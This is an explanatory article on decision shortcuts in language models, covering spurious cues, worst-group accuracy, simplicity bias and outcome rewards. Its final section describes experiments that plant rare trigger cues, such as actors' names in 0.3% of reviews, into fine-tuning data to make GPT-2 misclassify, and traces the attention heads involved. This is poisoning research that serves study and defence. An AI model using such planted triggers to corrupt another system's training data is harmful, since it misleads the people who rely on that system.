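# Decision shortcuts and errors on rare subgroups in large language models

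## What a decision shortcut is and why it fails on rare cases

A decision shortcut is a rule that predicts the right answer from something that usually accompanies that answer but does not determine it. Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, can learn such rules in training. On most inputs nobody would notice, because the shortcut and the proper method give the same answer. When the two give different answers, the model errs in the same direction each time, but these inputs are so rare that the errors barely change its overall score.

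In pre-training, a language model is trained on a vast amount of text to predict each next word or piece of a word, which adjusts its internal numbers, called weights. Fine-tuning continues the training on a narrower dataset, such as reviews with their ratings. After that, the weights usually stay fixed, and people guide the model through the prompt, the text they give it. If the prompt includes a few solved examples, the model can learn the task from them without any change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning.

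Shortcuts can enter at any of these points. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls a shortcut "instinctive" if the model learned it in training and "acquired" if it comes from the examples in the prompt. For example, if every example that mentions flowers is labeled "positive", the model may label a complaint about flowers positive too.

### An example with numbers

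Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, give the case of beer reviews in which casual language goes with high ratings and formal language with low ones, since professional critics write formally and are harder to please. Formality is here the spurious cue, the feature a shortcut relies on. The core feature, the information that does determine the right answer, is the opinion of the beer that the review expresses. (In the test data they went on to build, Zhou and colleagues turned the link round and paired formal language with praise. The logic is the same either way.)

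In this invented example, two readers classify 1,000 reviews, half of them positive. One follows the rule "casual means positive", and the other judges only by content and is right 90% of the time, whatever the style.

| Subgroup | Reviews | "Casual means positive" | Reader of content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, casual | 475 | 100% right | 90% right |
| Positive, formal | 25 | 0% right | 90% right |
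| Negative, formal | 475 | 100% right | 90% right |
| Negative, casual | 25 | 0% right | 90% right |
| **Average accuracy** | 1,000 | 95% | 90% |
| **Worst-group accuracy** | | 0% | 90% |

A subgroup is a set of cases that share a property, which in this table is a combination of a right answer and a cue. The two subgroups with 25 cases each are conflict groups, in which the cue points to the wrong answer. Average accuracy is the share of all cases answered correctly, and worst-group accuracy is the accuracy in the subgroup with the lowest accuracy. Anyone who chose between the two methods by average accuracy would choose the shortcut, because it makes 50 mistakes and the method that reads the content makes 100.

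Combining the two methods gives no better average accuracy than using style alone. Of the 500 casual reviews, the reader of content will call about 70 negative, but roughly 48 of those are positive reviews misread. Overruling the reader whenever the style is casual therefore raises average accuracy. The same holds in reverse for formal reviews, so the best average accuracy available from style plus a 90% reliable verdict on content is 95%, which is reached by ignoring the content.

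Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, put the role of the cue into a formula. They treat every input as a core feature plus a list of attributes, meaning incidental properties such as style or background, and use Bayes' theorem to split the probability of an answer into three factors:

P(answer | input) = [P(core | answer) ÷ P(core)] × [P(attribute | answer, core) ÷ P(attribute | core)] × P(answer)

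The middle factor measures how much more common an attribute is with a given answer than overall. If we ignore the core feature for simplicity, casual style has a factor of 0.95 ÷ 0.5 = 1.9 for "positive" and 0.05 ÷ 0.5 = 0.1 for "negative", so it multiplies the odds of "positive" by 1.9 ÷ 0.1 = 19. If style were unrelated to the verdict, both factors would be 1. Yang and colleagues call a correlation spurious when the factor is far above 1 in the training data but 1 in the test data.

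A spurious correlation is one of four ways the make-up of the data can change and lower accuracy on a subgroup. In the other three, some attributes are scarce in training, some answers are scarce, or some attributes are missing from the training data and appear only in use. Only a spurious correlation involves a cue that stands in for the answer.

### From rare errors to common ones

The shortcut's 95% accuracy holds only while the mix of reviews stays the same. Suppose a trade magazine uses the model, and 30% of its reviews are conflict cases. The shortcut is now right 70% of the time, while a model that reads the content is still right 90% of the time. The two are equally accurate when 10% of reviews are conflict cases. A change in subgroup shares between training and use is called subpopulation shift. It is one way for cases to be out-of-distribution, meaning they come from a different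 mix or source than the training data.

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy a method can have under shifts of this kind, because accuracy on any mixture of the four cells is a weighted average of the four cell accuracies and cannot fall below the smallest of them. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) state the same result for expected loss, the penalty that training is meant to reduce. The worst expected loss over all possible mixtures of the groups equals the expected loss on the worst single group. A method with 90% accuracy in every cell therefore keeps 90% however the proportions change, while the shortcut has no such guarantee. The guarantee covers only new proportions of the listed groups, and a review in verse or in Portuguese may belong to none of them.

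Sagawa and colleagues also measured the gap between the two scores in practice. They fine-tuned BERT, a language model from 2018, on MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. For each pair, the model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Words like "never" and "nobody" are much more common in the contradictions, an accident of how crowd workers wrote the sentences. The researchers split the data into six groups by the right answer and whether a negation word was present. On the test data, the model's accuracy was 82.5% on average and 65.7% on its worst group. The smallest group, pairs with a negation word in which the second sentence follows from the first, had 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples. The gap was wider for an image model that had to tell waterbirds from landbirds after the researchers had pasted most waterbirds onto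 water backgrounds and most landbirds onto land. It scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group.

The researchers in these experiments knew which groups to check. Often nobody does, and a good average can hide a failing subset indefinitely. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, called this problem hidden stratification, meaning that the data contain subsets that the labels don't identify and on which performance differs. In their clearest example, a radiologist reviewed the errors of a model that detected pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) on chest X-rays, and found that many of the missed cases had no chest drain. Doctors treat pneumothorax with this tube, so its presence is strong evidence of the condition, but it appears only once treatment has begun, when detection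 is no longer useful.

The radiologist then labelled the test images for drains. The model's overall AUC was 0.87 (the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen sick patient above a randomly chosen healthy one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The AUC was 0.94 for pneumothorax with a drain and 0.77 without one. Drains were present in 80% of the pneumothorax cases, which kept the overall AUC fairly high. The other 20% were untreated, and these are the patients whose lives are in danger.

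But a low score on a subgroup does not by itself prove that a model is using a shortcut. In the same paper, a model for detecting hip fractures found 98.1% of fractures overall but only 90.0% of the subtle ones, with no apparent misleading cue. Subtle fractures are faint, and there were few of them. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues list rarity, faint features and unreliable labels as causes alongside spurious cues. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) still describes medical imaging systems that do well on average but fail on particular subsets, often because they rely on cues such as traces of the hospital where the image was taken. It adds that the subsets that matter need not match the patient data developers have.

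### Where the term comes from

The usual definition of a shortcut comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which describes shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. Its example is a toy network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left and the moons are in the other two corners. The rule "any white pixel means star" fails even on the training pictures, and a rule that only memorises those pictures fails on new ones from the same source. Classifying by location, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) or by shape works on both sets. The network had learned to use location, but only shape still works once the objects move around and change size.

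These three rules therefore score the same on a test set drawn at random from the same source as the training data. This is the extreme case, with no conflict groups at all, which *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) calls a perfect spurious correlation. The review example is milder and probably more typical. Conflict cases like its 50 would appear in any reasonably large random test set, and anyone who sorted the results by cell would see the failure immediately.

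Geirhos and colleagues acknowledged that the phenomenon was already known under other names, including dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect. The latter is named after a horse that seemed able to solve simple intellectual tasks but was responding to involuntary cues from its handler. Du, He and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*, reviewed the evidence for language models, mostly ones with under a billion weights. They sorted the shortcut cues into single words, word overlap between two texts, the position of the answer, and style. By 2024, researchers had applied the same idea to prompted models, in the survey by Song and colleagues and in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024), which uses the 2020 definition.

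*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) quotes a second definition from a 2024 review by Steinmann and colleagues, in which a shortcut occurs when a model "used a spurious correlation as the basis for its decision making". The 2020 wording requires a test that the rule fails. Steinmann and colleagues refer instead to the basis of the decision, so their definition covers a model that can rely on a bad cue for years before anyone runs the test that exposes it.

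The phrase "decision shortcuts" appears in work on vision-language models, which process images together with text. In *Spurious Feature Eraser*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2024) use it for a model's tendency to base its decisions on simple and possibly superficial features. They tested whether CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, could tell spiders from crabs. It was right only about 42% of the time on pictures of spiders on a beach, but its accuracy rose to 90% when they cut away the background.

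### Errors that look similar

The spider experiment helps separate shortcuts from missing knowledge. CLIP could evidently recognise a spider, but the beach background interfered. Some of the 48-point gain may come from the picture being simpler without a background, though hardly all of it. By contrast, removing a misleading cue would not help a model that had never learned the relevant fact.

Random errors and shortcut errors fall in different places. In the review example, the content reader's 100 mistakes are spread over all four cells in proportion to their size, while the shortcut's 50 are all in two cells. Asking several times and taking a majority vote can cancel random errors, but it can't correct a rule that gives the same wrong answer every time. Small cells need some care, because a reader who is right 90% of the time could easily get 21 or 24 out of 25 reviews right by luck. A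 score of 84% in one cell therefore means little, but luck can't explain a score of 0 out of 25.

Shortcuts and social biases partly overlap. Song and colleagues use "bias" in their survey to mean systematic error, as distinct from the cultural and social biases that fairness researchers study. A model that relies on formal style in a beer review does not obviously harm anyone, but a shortcut can also rely on a demographic cue. Du and colleagues give the example of a model that links surnames or ZIP codes with the rejection of mortgage applications, which is both a shortcut and a social bias. A social bias can also exist without a shortcut. If prejudiced loan officers made the decisions in the training data, a model that reproduces those decisions accurately has learned the wrong answers.

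Writers on language models use the phrase "long tail" in two senses. In one sense, the tail consists of rare facts. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) survey this field in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*. They observe that it has no agreed definition and sort the rare material into four kinds: languages and dialects with little text, cultures with little presence online, specialised domains, and events that are very recent or long forgotten. Rare diseases and the procedural rules of lower courts are typical examples. The natural remedy is to give the model the missing fact.

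In the other sense of rarity, every ingredient is familiar and only the combination is rare. Formal language, praise and beer each appear thousands of times in a language model's training data, but a formal rave about a beer is rare. In *Invariant Feature Learning for Generalized Long-Tailed Classification*, Tang, Tao and colleagues (2022) study this problem in images. Tractors usually appear in fields, so a model is more likely to mistake a harvester for a tractor when it is photographed in a field. Tang, Tao and colleagues show that the imbalance remains even when a dataset has the same number of pictures of every kind of object, because within each kind some colours, postures and settings are common and others rare. Badhe and colleagues also touch on this sense, which they call compositional rarity. Their example is text that switches between two languages, which models handle poorly even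 though its components are familiar.

Shortcut errors belong mainly to this second tail, where collecting more data is a much less promising solution. Tang and colleagues consider it impossible to balance all attributes strictly because the combinations are innumerable. Twenty yes-or-no features alone allow 1,048,576 of them. Each combination may be negligible on its own, but if 500 kinds of conflict case each account for one request in 10,000, together they make up 5% of all requests, the same share as the two small cells in the review example. A random test of 10,000 requests would contain only about one case of each kind.

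## Why training on averages favours shortcuts

Training adjusts a model's weights to lower a single number, the average loss over the training examples. Researchers call this empirical risk minimisation (ERM), where "risk" means expected loss. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, write the overall risk as a sum over subgroups:

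R(h) = Σ π_G × R_G(h)

Here h is the model, π_G is the share of cases in subgroup G, and R_G(h) is the model's expected loss within that subgroup. Each subgroup contributes π_G R_G(h) to the total, so a small subgroup can have a very large loss without raising the total much. The smallest MultiNLI group has a share of 0.0074, so a model that got every example in it wrong would lose only about 0.74 percentage points of training accuracy.

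The same shares determine how much each group counts in the gradient, which measures how the loss changes with each of the model's weights. In the beer reviews, moving from style to content gains 90 points of accuracy on the 5% of conflict cases, which raises overall accuracy by 4.5 points. But it loses 10 points on the other 95%, which lowers overall accuracy by 9.5 points, so training on the average favours style.

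### The review example as a derivation

Take the simplest model that can use both cues. Let y be +1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one. Let style be +1 for casual and −1 for formal, and let content be +1 if the text reads as praise and −1 if it reads as a complaint. Style matches the label 95% of the time and content 90%, independently of each other once the label is fixed. The model computes a score,

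score = w_style × style + w_content × content,

and predicts "positive" when the score is above zero. Its logistic loss on a review is ln(1 + e^(−y × score)), which is large when the score has the wrong sign.

Gradient descent moves the weights in small steps that lower the average loss. When both weights are zero, the gradient for a cue x has size ½E[yx], half the average product of label and cue:

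- Style: ½ × (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.45
- Content: ½ × (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.40

Style therefore gets the larger weight from the first step, and the model already follows style whenever the two cues disagree. The weight on content never catches up to the weight on style, at least if the steps are small. If the two weights ever became equal, the next step would make the style weight larger again, because only style is right on 9.5% of reviews and only content is right on 4.5%.

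The weights that minimise the expected loss follow from Bayes' theorem. The style cue is right 95% of the time, so it multiplies the odds of its answer by 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19. The content cue is right 90% of the time, so it multiplies them by 9. The score is the logarithm of the odds, so the best weights are ln 19 ≈ 2.94 for style and ln 9 ≈ 2.20 for content. For a casual complaint, the score is ln 19 − ln 9 ≈ 0.75. This gives odds of 19 to 9, or a 68% probability, that the review is positive.

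That probability is correct for the training data, where roughly 48 of the 70 apparent casual complaints were misread praise. The model's error on a genuine casual complaint is therefore optimal for that mix, so neither longer training nor more reviews from the same source would remove it.

The result depends on how accurately the model extracts the content cue. If that cue were right 99% of the time, its weight would be ln 99 ≈ 4.60 and it would overrule style. Two independent content cues, each right 90% of the time, would also overrule style, with a combined weight of 4.39. Current language models can presumably tell praise from complaint in most beer reviews, so this calculation applies better to tasks where the core feature is hard to extract than to tasks where it is obvious.

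### When the mix changes

The shortcut is optimal only while conflict cases make up less than 10% of the mix. Above that, it is less accurate than the content reader, and at 40% conflict cases it is wrong 40% of the time.

The model's probabilities are also wrong. At 40% conflict, content is right in six of every seven disagreements (0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 of all cases, against 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 for style), but the trained model still gives 68% to the answer that style suggests. Retraining from scratch on the new mix would cut style's weight to ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4) ≈ 0.41 and leave content's weight at 2.20.

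The original data contained some conflict cases. Suppose instead that both cues had matched the label in every review. Style and content would then always have the same value, and the loss would depend only on the sum of their weights. Weights of 3 and 0 would fit as well as 0 and 3, and the gradients for the two weights would be identical. Collecting more such reviews would not help. Telling the cues apart would require other information, such as reviews from another source or the knowledge that a review's formality does not express an opinion about the beer.

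*Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) makes the corresponding argument for language models. It distinguishes P(Y|X), how often an answer accompanies an input, from P(Y|do(X)), how the answer would behave if someone intervened to change the input. According to the paper, observational data alone cannot separate the shortcut from the causal target, because the next-word prediction loss gives identical gradients for both. This seems right if the shortcut and the target always agree in the training data, but too strong if they sometimes disagree. Pre-training text comes from many sources and surely includes some enthusiastic beer reviews written in formal language. A perfect correlation is more likely in a narrow fine-tuning set.

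When two features fit the training data equally well, other factors, such as the scale of each feature, may determine which one the model relies on more. If style were coded as ±3 instead of ±1 in the tied example, the first gradient for its weight would be three times as large, and its contribution to the score after one step would be nine times as large.

### Simple features first

A more general possible explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of standard training to find simple rules. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured a feature's complexity by the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to use it fully. The boundary needs one piece if one class has low values and the other has high values, and four if the classes alternate in five bands.

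The researchers built data with one simple feature and 49 complex ones, each sufficient on its own for perfect classification. The trained networks used only the simple feature. They still ranked the cases perfectly when the researchers scrambled all 49 complex features, but their ranking fell to chance when the researchers scrambled the simple one. The networks could learn the complex features, since they reached 100% accuracy without the simple one. In a version with pictures, each image showed a handwritten 0 or 1 above a car or a truck. The networks relied on the digit and ignored the vehicle, although one of them could reach 95.4% accuracy on the vehicles alone.

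In a further experiment, more relevant to shortcuts, Shah and colleagues made the simple feature noisy, so that it allowed only 95% accuracy, and left the complex features (now with seven bands) perfectly predictive. Small networks still relied on the simple feature alone and scored about 95% on new data, even after a search over training settings. In the review calculation, training favoured style because it was the better predictor, but these networks relied on the worse predictor, which lowered their average accuracy too.

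Shah and colleagues also proved that training produces this preference in networks with one hidden layer, on a stylised dataset with one simple feature and one three-band feature. The evidence is strong for these datasets and much weaker for text. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) observe in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that the earlier demonstrations used semi-synthetic data because the field had no general, rigorous definition of a feature. Their own definition and proofs also concern networks with one hidden layer. Shah and colleagues hypothesise that the spurious cues in real data are the simple ones. This is plausible for a cue like the word "never", which a model can spot without comparing two sentences.

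### Shortcuts when the core feature is easy and perfect

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, asked whether a model would still use a spurious cue if nothing forced it to. They made the task as easy as they could:

- The core feature determines the label perfectly.
- Its distribution is the same in training and in use.
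- The cue is independent of the core feature once the label is fixed.
- The cue has only two values in training.
- The two arrive as separate inputs, so the model need not disentangle them.

Linear classifiers trained by gradient descent can rely on the cue even then, for two reasons.

One is that the cue's early influence fades very slowly during training. If the cue agrees with the label with probability p, the first step changes its weight in proportion to 2p − 1. For p = 0.95 this is 0.9, which the logistic loss halves to the 0.45 found above. Training does move towards the classifier with the widest margin, meaning the largest gap between the boundary and the nearest example, and that classifier may give the cue no weight at all. But gradients shrink as the model fits the examples, which slows this movement. The cue's contribution relative to the core feature falls roughly as ln(p ÷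 (1 − p)) ÷ ln t, where t is training time. Halving it means squaring the time, for instance from a thousand steps to a million.

Nagarajan and colleagues isolated this effect with neural networks on images. They took a dataset with equal numbers of agreeing and conflicting examples and copied the agreeing ones until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Copies add no new information about the core feature, yet the networks trained on the lopsided set relied more on the cue. (In the simplest linear case the remaining weight does no harm while the cue keeps its original strength, because the core feature still outweighs it. The danger comes if the cue is stronger in use.)

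The other reason is geometric and would persist with unlimited training time. In the image data they examined, a classifier needs larger weights to separate many examples by a fixed margin than to separate a few. If it uses only the core feature, that feature must separate the whole dataset. Using the cue for the majority and the core feature for the remaining conflict cases can require less total weight, and the widest-margin classifier is the one with the smallest weights. By their theorem, the cue's weight is at least 1 − 2√r, where r is the weight size needed for the conflict cases alone divided by that needed for all cases. With r = 0.04, the cue's weight is at least 0.6. Reversing the cue then shifts the score by at least 1.2, enough to flip an example that sat at the margin of 1.

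Nagarajan and colleagues took the growth of the weights as an observed fact and did not explain it. In their easy tasks, linear models stop relying on the cue once both imbalances are gone, but the team expects further causes in deep networks and harder tasks. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) supports the geometric account. In its linear task, the model preferred the shortcut to a perfect stable feature and overfitted the examples that the shortcut got wrong. The training loss was around 10⁻⁹, so the optimiser had not got stuck.

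### Large models and memorised exceptions

Overparameterised models, which have more weights than they need to fit every training example, can also memorise the conflict cases. In the 1,000 reviews, a model that follows style has 50 exceptions to memorise, and one that follows the 90% content cue has 100. After memorising them, both would score 100% in training. The memorised exceptions don't help on new reviews, so the first model still fails on the conflict groups.

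Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, found evidence that training favours the solution that requires less memorisation. They used reweighting, which multiplies the loss on rare groups so that every group counts equally. Networks were trained to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits in which blond men were rare. With reweighting, the smallest network had an error of 25.6% on its worst group. In networks large enough to fit all the training data, worst-group error rose above 60%, although average error fell. Without reweighting, worst-group error was high at every size, which suggests that larger size made reweighting ineffective rather than creating the problem.

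Their theory explains this using a linear model with many noise inputs, where memorising an example requires extra weight on that example's noise. The total extra weight grows with the number of conflict cases for a rule based on the cue, but with the size of the whole dataset for a rule based on a noisy core feature. When conflict cases are scarce, the rule based on the cue needs less extra weight, and reweighting the examples does not change the widest-margin solution.

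Worst-group error is formally guaranteed to be at least two-thirds only under demanding conditions. Conflict cases must make up at most one in 2,001 examples, there must be at least 100 of them, and the cue must be almost free of noise. Simulations showed the same pattern under milder conditions, with 10% conflict cases. Worst-group error was 28.5% for the best small model and about 55% for very large ones. When the groups were equal in size, the effect disappeared and large models did better.

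### How far this reaches pretrained language models

The older evidence suggests that larger language models are more robust, so size does not simply make shortcuts worse. Du and colleagues report that the large versions of BERT and RoBERTa generalised better than the base versions, with a smaller gap between performance on familiar and out-of-distribution tests, and that compressed models were less robust.

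The two findings are compatible because "larger" means something different in each. In one experiment, Sagawa and colleagues kept the pretrained image features fixed and enlarged only the layer on top, which added capacity to memorise. A larger pretrained language model also tends to have better features, so its content cue may be right 99% of the time instead of 90%. But the evidence for this compares BERT-era models on overall accuracy, so it doesn't show how scale affects the worst group in current models.

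Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a way to think about the trade. They treat learning as compression, in which the preferred rule minimises

model cost + N × excess data cost.

Model cost is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of training examples, and excess data cost is the number of extra bits per label needed because the rule predicts imperfectly. A shortcut takes few bits to describe. A more accurate rule takes more, but it gradually makes up the difference by saving a little on each example's label.

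Suppose, using invented figures for the reviews, that a content rule that is right 99% of the time takes 10,000 more bits to describe than the style rule. Style leaves 0.286 bits of uncertainty per label and content leaves 0.081, so the content rule saves about 0.206 bits per review and makes up for its longer description after about 49,000 reviews. If pre-training had already supplied most of the rule and only 1,000 extra bits remained, about 4,900 reviews would be enough. The 90% content cue leaves 0.469 bits per label, more than style does, so it never overtakes style, however large N becomes.

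Marty and colleagues tested the theory on handwritten digits with a colour cue and a watermark. The dataset sizes at which networks switched features correlated at 0.976 with the theory's predictions. More data first moved the networks from colour to digit shape. In a second set-up, still more data moved them from shape to the watermarks, which were complex to learn and more predictive in training, but unreliable elsewhere. More data can therefore remove one shortcut and later lead networks to adopt another. These networks started from random weights, so the experiments did not test the argued benefit of pre-training. The theory also assumes that each rule uses a separate set of features, whereas real models blend them.

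The mix of groups in the fine-tuning data also still matters after pre-training. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied a strong pretrained model that learns from labels produced by a weaker one. They modelled fine-tuning as linear regression on pretrained features and assumed that the strong model's features partly separate the core information from the group information. With enough labels, the strong model then always outperforms the weaker one if the rare group has the same share in both models' training data. If the shares differ, the advantage shrinks with the square of the difference and can vanish.

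Training can also weaken a shortcut. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) proposes that once a model has fully learned a shortcut, the examples it gets right produce little gradient, so conflict cases gain relative influence and capable models can overcome the simplicity bias. The logistic model shows this shift in influence. With a style weight of 2.94 and no content weight, each conflict case has 19 times the gradient of an ordinary one, so the 5% of cases that conflict have as much total gradient as the other 95%. Depending on the model, this pressure may produce a better reading of the content or a memorised exception, and we can't use the linear theories to predict which will happen in a large transformer.

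### Rewarding only the final answer

Language models that solve problems step by step are often trained with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes out a solution and receives a reward. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, while a process reward also scores the intermediate steps. In *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that outcome rewards bias models towards reasoning shortcuts, and that more data of the same kind does not necessarily help.

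Their argument rests on two assumptions. The first is that, on the training problems, the core feature tells us nothing more about the reward once we know the shortcut feature. The second is that the shortcut is much easier to learn. A model can then earn nearly the full reward from the shortcut alone, and training favours it for its ease. For use outside the training distribution they derive a lower bound,

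expected loss ≥ (1 − η) × δ,

where η is the share of the problem space on which the shortcut agrees with proper reasoning, and δ is the least loss the shortcut incurs on the rest. The number of training examples does not appear. If we count errors as loss and take the reviews at 40% conflict, η is 0.6 and δ is 1, which gives the 40% error rate calculated earlier.

The first assumption is much stronger than a high correlation. It fails in the review data, where a casual review has a 99.4% probability of a positive label if the content cue indicates praise and 68% if it indicates a complaint. The assumption holds exactly when the shortcut and the right answer always agree in training, or when the core feature is too weak to add any information. If a shortcut fails on 5% of training problems and the model could solve those properly, the outcome reward itself favours learning to do so.

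The second assumption may not carry over to reinforcement learning, because Chen and colleagues define ease of learning by the number of examples needed from random initial weights. Reinforcement learning usually starts from a pretrained model, which may already have much of the reasoning. They acknowledge that their conclusion is weaker where the core mechanism is comparatively simple. The derivation of the bound starts from a model that already follows a shortcut, so the bound measures the damage in that case and doesn't show that outcome training creates shortcuts.

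To test the theory, Chen and colleagues gave three models 472 mathematics problems, each in its original form and in a version that changed a rule, for example by putting addition before multiplication. The last column below is the altered score divided by the standard one.

| Model | Reward | Standard rules | Altered rules | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Outcome | 68.0% | 38.1% | 56% |
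| Qwen2.5-3B | Process | 69.9% | 58.7% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Outcome | 79.2% | 43.6% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Process | 81.1% | 73.4% | 90% |
| Llama-3-8B | Outcome | 46.4% | 22.0% | 47% |
| Llama-3-8B | Process | 47.8% | 36.8% | 77% |

The difference between the two rewards is large and in the same direction in all three models. Models trained on outcomes often restated the new rule and then calculated with the old one. But the old rule is the ordinary order of operations, which the models knew from pre-training and is correct almost everywhere. The comparison also has no scores from before the reward training, so it can't show whether outcome rewards produced the habit or failed to remove it.

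Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models may memorise shortcuts better, because the gap was wider in the 7B model (35.6 points) than in the 3B model (29.9 points). The last column gives little support for this. Under outcome rewards, the two models kept almost the same share of their standard accuracy, and the larger one did better on both versions. The experiment covered only three models of at most 8 billion weights, so it is a poor guide to much larger systems, as Chen and colleagues caution.

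## Experiments that plant a shortcut and watch the model learn it

The calculations so far assumed a link between cue and answer, but researchers can also create one in an experiment. They take a task with known answers, add a cue that appears with one answer more often than chance, and train the model on this data. Then they test it on cases where the cue points to the wrong answer. Because the researchers chose where to put the cue, they know it has no other connection with the answer, so if the model's errors follow the cue, the planted correlation caused them.

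Researchers can vary how often the cue appears and how reliably it accompanies a particular answer when it does. In the beer reviews, every text had a style, and the style matched the verdict 95% of the time. A cue can also be very rare but perfectly reliable.

### Two actors in 25,000 film reviews

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted actors' names in film reviews. They shortened 24,862 training reviews, half of them positive, to two sentences each. In 72 of these reviews (0.3%), they inserted an actor's name, using one actor only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones. Then they trained GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to label reviews as positive or negative. They tested the model on about 10,000 other reviews, each in three versions that differed only in the actor's name.

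| Test reviews | Original name | Name planted in positive reviews | Name planted in negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 84.1% right | 96.8% right | 54.3% right |
| Negative | 69.9% right | 33.4% right | 87.4% right |

Changing one name to the misleading one lowered accuracy by 33 points on average, even though 99.7% of the training reviews did not contain the cue. Its rarity gave little protection because the weight a model gives a cue depends mainly on how reliable the cue is when it appears. In training, the planted names always indicated the correct label, while the rest of the review led GPT-2 to the correct label only 77% of the time. In the logistic model of the last section, the best weight for a content cue that is right 77% of the time is ln(77 ÷ 23) ≈ 1.2, while the weight for a cue that is never wrong has no upper limit.

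When 1% of the training reviews contained planted names, the model misclassified every test review with a misleading name. Planting names in 0.1%, about 25 reviews, also had a clear effect. Even when a fifth of the reviews containing a name had the opposite verdict, at 0.1% per name, a misleading name still lowered accuracy by 4 points.

### Finding the shortcut inside the network

Each layer of GPT-2 has several attention heads, which copy information from earlier words to the current position, and an MLP, which transforms the information at each position. To find out which of these components the shortcut depended on, Eshuijs and colleagues ran the same positive review twice, once with the misleading name and once with a random name of the same length and gender. They then repeated the run with the misleading name, but replaced one component's output with its output from the random-name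 run. If the scores for the two labels changed a lot, that component mattered.

One attention head in layer 11 mattered most, followed by two in layer 10. These heads attended strongly to the planted name and pushed the prediction towards the label associated with it. The first MLP layer also contributed, probably by retrieving what the model had learned about the name. Eshuijs and colleagues call this a premature decision because the label information forms at the name instead of after the whole review. When they transplanted this pathway's activity into reviews with a neutral name, this reproduced 11.0 points of the 19.5-point drop in accuracy caused by the misleading name.

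Disabling the heads reduced the average accuracy drop caused by a misleading name from 30 points to 6, and changed accuracy on the original reviews by less than one point. The name planted in negative reviews became almost harmless, but the one planted in positive reviews still lowered accuracy on negative reviews from 73.1% to 61.8%. The researchers caution that later heads can compensate for disabled ones and that other kinds of shortcut may work differently. A cue like formality is spread over a whole text, so there is no single word for a head to attend to.

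### Sentence patterns tied to subject areas

Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, studied the grammatical pattern of a sentence as a cue. Such a pattern is harder to notice than a suspicious name, which developers can search for in their data. They represent the pattern as a sequence of parts of speech, so "Where is Paris located?" becomes adverb, verb, proper noun, participle. If questions about geography often have this pattern, a model may learn to associate the pattern itself with geography. In the paper's illustration, a model answers "France" even to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has a similar pattern but no meaning.

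To plant such a link, the researchers took pairs of related items from Wikipedia, such as Paris and France. The pairs covered 17 kinds of fact in four areas: places, people, organisations and creative works. Each kind of fact had its own sentence pattern, worded neutrally so that no word would reveal the area. For example, a place "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" its country. The training set had 21,606 examples about 10,225 subjects.

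The researchers fine-tuned openly available OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion weights. They then asked for the same facts in five wordings, first with the pattern that belonged to the fact and then with a pattern from another area. The table gives the accuracy of the instruction-tuned versions, which had already been trained further to follow instructions.

| Wording | 1B: own → other pattern | 7B: own → other pattern | 13B: own → other pattern |
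|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.93 → 0.42 | 0.92 → 0.51 | 0.94 → 0.40 |
| Synonyms | 0.91 → 0.40 | 0.91 → 0.43 | 0.93 → 0.42 |
| Antonyms | 0.90 → 0.41 | 0.90 → 0.49 | 0.93 → 0.56 |
| Random words, same parts of speech | 0.24 → 0.25 | 0.22 → 0.27 | 0.13 → 0.24 |
| Paraphrase with a new structure | 0.53 → 0.44 | 0.75 → 0.63 | 0.84 → 0.50 |

In the first three rows, accuracy was at least 0.90 with the familiar pattern and fell by 0.37 to 0.54 with a pattern from elsewhere. Accuracy was about as high with antonyms as with synonyms, although antonyms reverse the meaning, so the models' answers depended little on the stated relation between the two items. But the pattern was not enough by itself. With random words in the right grammatical slots, accuracy was at most 0.28 in every model, so the "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" example looks like an exception.

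Increasing model size did not solve the problem, and the 13B model lost 0.54 on the training wording, slightly more than the 1B model. Larger models handled paraphrases in the familiar area much better (0.53, 0.75 and 0.84), but at 13B most of that gain disappeared when the paraphrase came from another area. The base versions, without instruction tuning, behaved in broadly the same way.

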